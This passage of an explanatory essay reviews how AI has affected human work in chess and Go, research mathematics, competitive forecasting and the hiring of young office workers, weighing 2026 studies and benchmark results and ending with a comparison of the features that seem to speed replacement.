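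Go has fared less well. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and cited unbeatable AI as one reason. Myongji University in South Korea, which had offered a degree in Go since 1997, decided to close the department. But South Korean universities are short of students in general, and in Japan the number of Go players had been falling for decades before AlphaGo. The remaining professionals play better than their predecessors did. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, and found that the quality of decisions barely changed for decades, then rose after AlphaGo as players tried more new moves.

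The usual explanation is that spectators and sponsors pay to see people compete. The strongest support for it comes from within chess. Working out the best move takes the same skill at home before a game as it does on stage. People still play the games, but programs have taken over nearly all the calculation in preparation, which nobody watches.

### Mathematics

AI progressed much faster in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a report from the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, leading models still struggled with arithmetic three years earlier. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) puts the tipping point in July 2025, when models achieved gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and mathematicians who had dismissed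 them began trying them. Sixteen months later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The broadest count comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), by Damon Binder, who studies AI risk at the funder Coefficient Giving. He ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been proved or disproved. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were resolved. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the average was below one a year and the highest count in any year was four.

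Ranking problems by how often papers mention them measures fame, which is only loosely related to difficulty. Papers mention some conjectures often because other results depend on them, while a harder problem in a small field gets few mentions. But mathematicians had years and strong reasons to work on the famous problems, so it is hard to argue that AI solved problems nobody had tried.

Binder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that disprove a general claim) made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These figures don't support another suspicion, that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a fast and patient searcher might find without much insight.

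People working without AI may not be solving fewer problems than before. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) quotes Binder's figures for the top 300 problems, 95 of which were solved in 2026. AI solved 88 of them, alone or with people, and people working without AI solved seven. Seven may be close to normal for a year of unaided work, even though it is only 7% of the problems solved. The same post compares 95 human proofs since 2000 with more than 500 by AI. The human figure can't be right as a count of all proofs, because mathematicians publish thousands every year.

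How often AI succeeds depends heavily on who picks the problems:

| Test | Problems attempted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier OpenAI announcement | OpenAI's selection | 45% |
| OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 | About 4,000 major open problems | 9%, including partial results |
| *FrontierMath Erdős* | 68 problems chosen for interest and difficulty | 3% for the best published score |

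The first two rows come from *On mass-produced math* by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026). OpenAI published 372 results at once and described 63% as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases. Mathematicians and OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics. The third row comes from *FrontierMath Erdős*, in which Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same problems, all still open in August 2026, and the same budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, so the score is already out of date, but the method is the right way to measure progress because nobody can choose the problems after seeing the answers.

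AI is cheap even at these low success rates. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, 4,000 attempts would cost $400,000 to $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the 234 or so full solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom's budget gives a similar figure of at most about $10,000 per problem solved. A mathematician's yearly salary is several times that, and many of these problems had gone unsolved for decades.

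In this kind of work, mathematicians now choose the problem before the proof and check and interpret it afterwards. Somebody has to confirm that the formal statement a computer checked is the conjecture people cared about, repair gaps, and work out what the new idea is. Working out the new idea takes expertise. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer said he was stunned to recognise a favourite technique of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

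In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the case for keeping people in this role. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but expected that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find some. He adds that this holds unless people are happy to let AI do the understanding and applying as well. Nothing in the record so far suggests that AI would be bad at it.

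Go players could keep competing with each other after AlphaGo, as Binder points out, but once a theorem is proved, nobody needs a second, slower proof for its own sake. A mathematician who spends five years on a problem may find that a model has solved it over a weekend. It is still unknown whether mathematicians will lose their jobs as a result. Universities hire on a yearly cycle, employ many mathematicians mainly to teach, and can't easily dismiss those with tenure, so the number of new positions would probably be affected first.

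### Forecasting

On Metaculus, a website for predicting future events, a team of ten professional forecasters regularly competes with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score against the professionals for each season:

| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
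| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. If the professionals gave that outcome 60%, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they typically gave it about 59.8%.

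The bots were further behind in mid-2025 than a year earlier, but they closed nearly the whole gap by the following spring. Anyone extrapolating from the first four seasons would have expected the gap to widen. The questions differ from season to season, so part of the change in the gap is noise.

Although the teams tied, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer of 2026. But professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before, and AI systems took first and second place in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone.

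Other tests give similar results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, leading models had probably matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises the serious objection that a tie on some ForecastBench questions is weak evidence of either forecaster's ability. On these questions, forecasters receive the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found that none had beaten that price. Two forecasters who stay close to it will get almost the same score whatever their ability.

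Profits would be better evidence, because a trader can't make money by repeating the market's price. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting exchange Kalshi in seven months, a claim he believes. That requires multiplying the money almost fivefold every month on average. A trader can do this with small stakes but soon runs out of people to bet against. Founders with the best results are also the most likely to talk about them.

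There is little sign yet that any human forecasters have lost work, but there is also little data that would show it. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks the models are close, and he now works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

### Young workers and AI

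Employment studies cover far more people, but researchers have to infer AI's effect from jobs in which many other things also changed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues), which the Banque de France published in October 2026, examines French hiring. In November, Statistics Canada published a study of Canadian hiring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the US government's household survey.

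| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI | A 19% gap by June 2026; none for experienced workers |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Occupations by exposure; firms by use of AI | Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations; total employment did not differ significantly |
| Statistics Canada | Hiring in jobs with more and less exposure | No broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially |
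| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates, older graduates and young people without degrees | No significant relative rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 |

The American figure of 19% is the fall in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations relative to the others, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths rose by about 10%. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is 19% below 1. Part of the gap may come from people who took a different kind of job. If two groups start with 100 workers each and five move from the first to the second, the ratio becomes 95 to 105, a gap of almost 10%, even though nobody is out of work.

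That may help explain why Fairlie and Wu found no jump in unemployment. They looked for one in several ways, including by counting graduates who had stopped searching but still wanted a job. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer and became a sales assistant appears in the payroll gap but not in the unemployment rate. Household surveys are also much smaller than payroll records and could miss a modest effect.

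In France, fewer people also left their jobs, so hiring could fall without reducing the number of employees. If a firm of 1,000 used to lose and hire 100 people a year and now loses and hires 80, it stays the same size but has 20 fewer openings. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. For people leaving university, this is a form of displacement, even though no machine has replaced an existing employee.

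None of these studies was an experiment, so they can't establish that AI caused the changes they found. Jobs exposed to AI are usually office jobs done on a computer, which were also affected by a hiring boom in the pandemic, rising interest rates and the spread of remote work. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that an earlier version of the American results probably didn't show an early effect of AI. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the US and UK beginning in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year, so AI can hardly explain any decline before then.

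Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are not estimating a causal effect, but they answer several rival explanations. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later. It remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

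Almost any slump hits newcomers first, because firms that need fewer people usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. This weakens the gap between young and experienced workers as evidence that AI is displacing workers. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and was flat or rising where they use it more to help with their own work. That pattern is better evidence, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce it.

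In contrast, Statistics Canada found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a common cause for at least part of the decline. This doesn't rule out a smaller additional effect from AI, but it is a good reason to distrust any study that reports falling youth employment without a comparison group.

I think AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody can yet say with confidence by how much. The American payroll sample doesn't show economy-wide displacement. Total employment in it grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

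### What seems to go with fast replacement

What happened to people in these fields seems to depend on whether the result is easy to check, whether the whole job happens on a computer, and whether buyers care only about the result.

| Work | Cheap to check | Purely digital | Only the result matters | People so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing chess or Go | Yes | Yes | No | Professionals still compete |
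| Analysing chess positions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Programs do nearly all the calculation |
| Solving known open problems | Often | Yes | Mostly | AI had a part in 93% of the top-300 solutions of 2026 |
| Forecasting | Only after the event | Yes | Yes | Roughly level, with little sign of lost work |
| Entry-level office work | Sometimes | Mostly | Mostly | Hiring of young people down, total employment steady |

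Chess is the best evidence for the last feature because playing and analysing differ in little else. Forecasting results suggest why checking matters. In the summer of 2026, a team of all 274 Metaculus bots scored −12, far worse than a team of the best ten. A customer who can't tell good bots from bad ones may therefore do better to keep a trusted person, and learning to tell them apart can take months of resolved questions.

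The evidence on digital work is mixed. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in French office occupations and a link between how much of a job people can do remotely and how easily AI can automate it. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work. But companies can also move jobs that people do from home to cheaper countries, and neither result separates the effect of AI from the effect of offshoring.

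Five kinds of work are far too few to tell which feature matters most, especially when all five are at least partly digital. They are also a biased sample. Researchers compare AI with people where results are easy to score, so AI was likely to do well early in these fields, and nursing or plumbing might look quite different. In programming, which is digital and partly checkable, output has already risen a great deal while the number of finished products has risen much less.

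The record is a particularly poor guide to timing. Chess professionals still make a living 29 years after Deep Blue, and farm horses took almost four decades to disappear, but unaided mathematicians lost most of their share of the famous problems within a year. A forecaster could start by asking which part of a new occupation resembles chess preparation and how many people that part employs.
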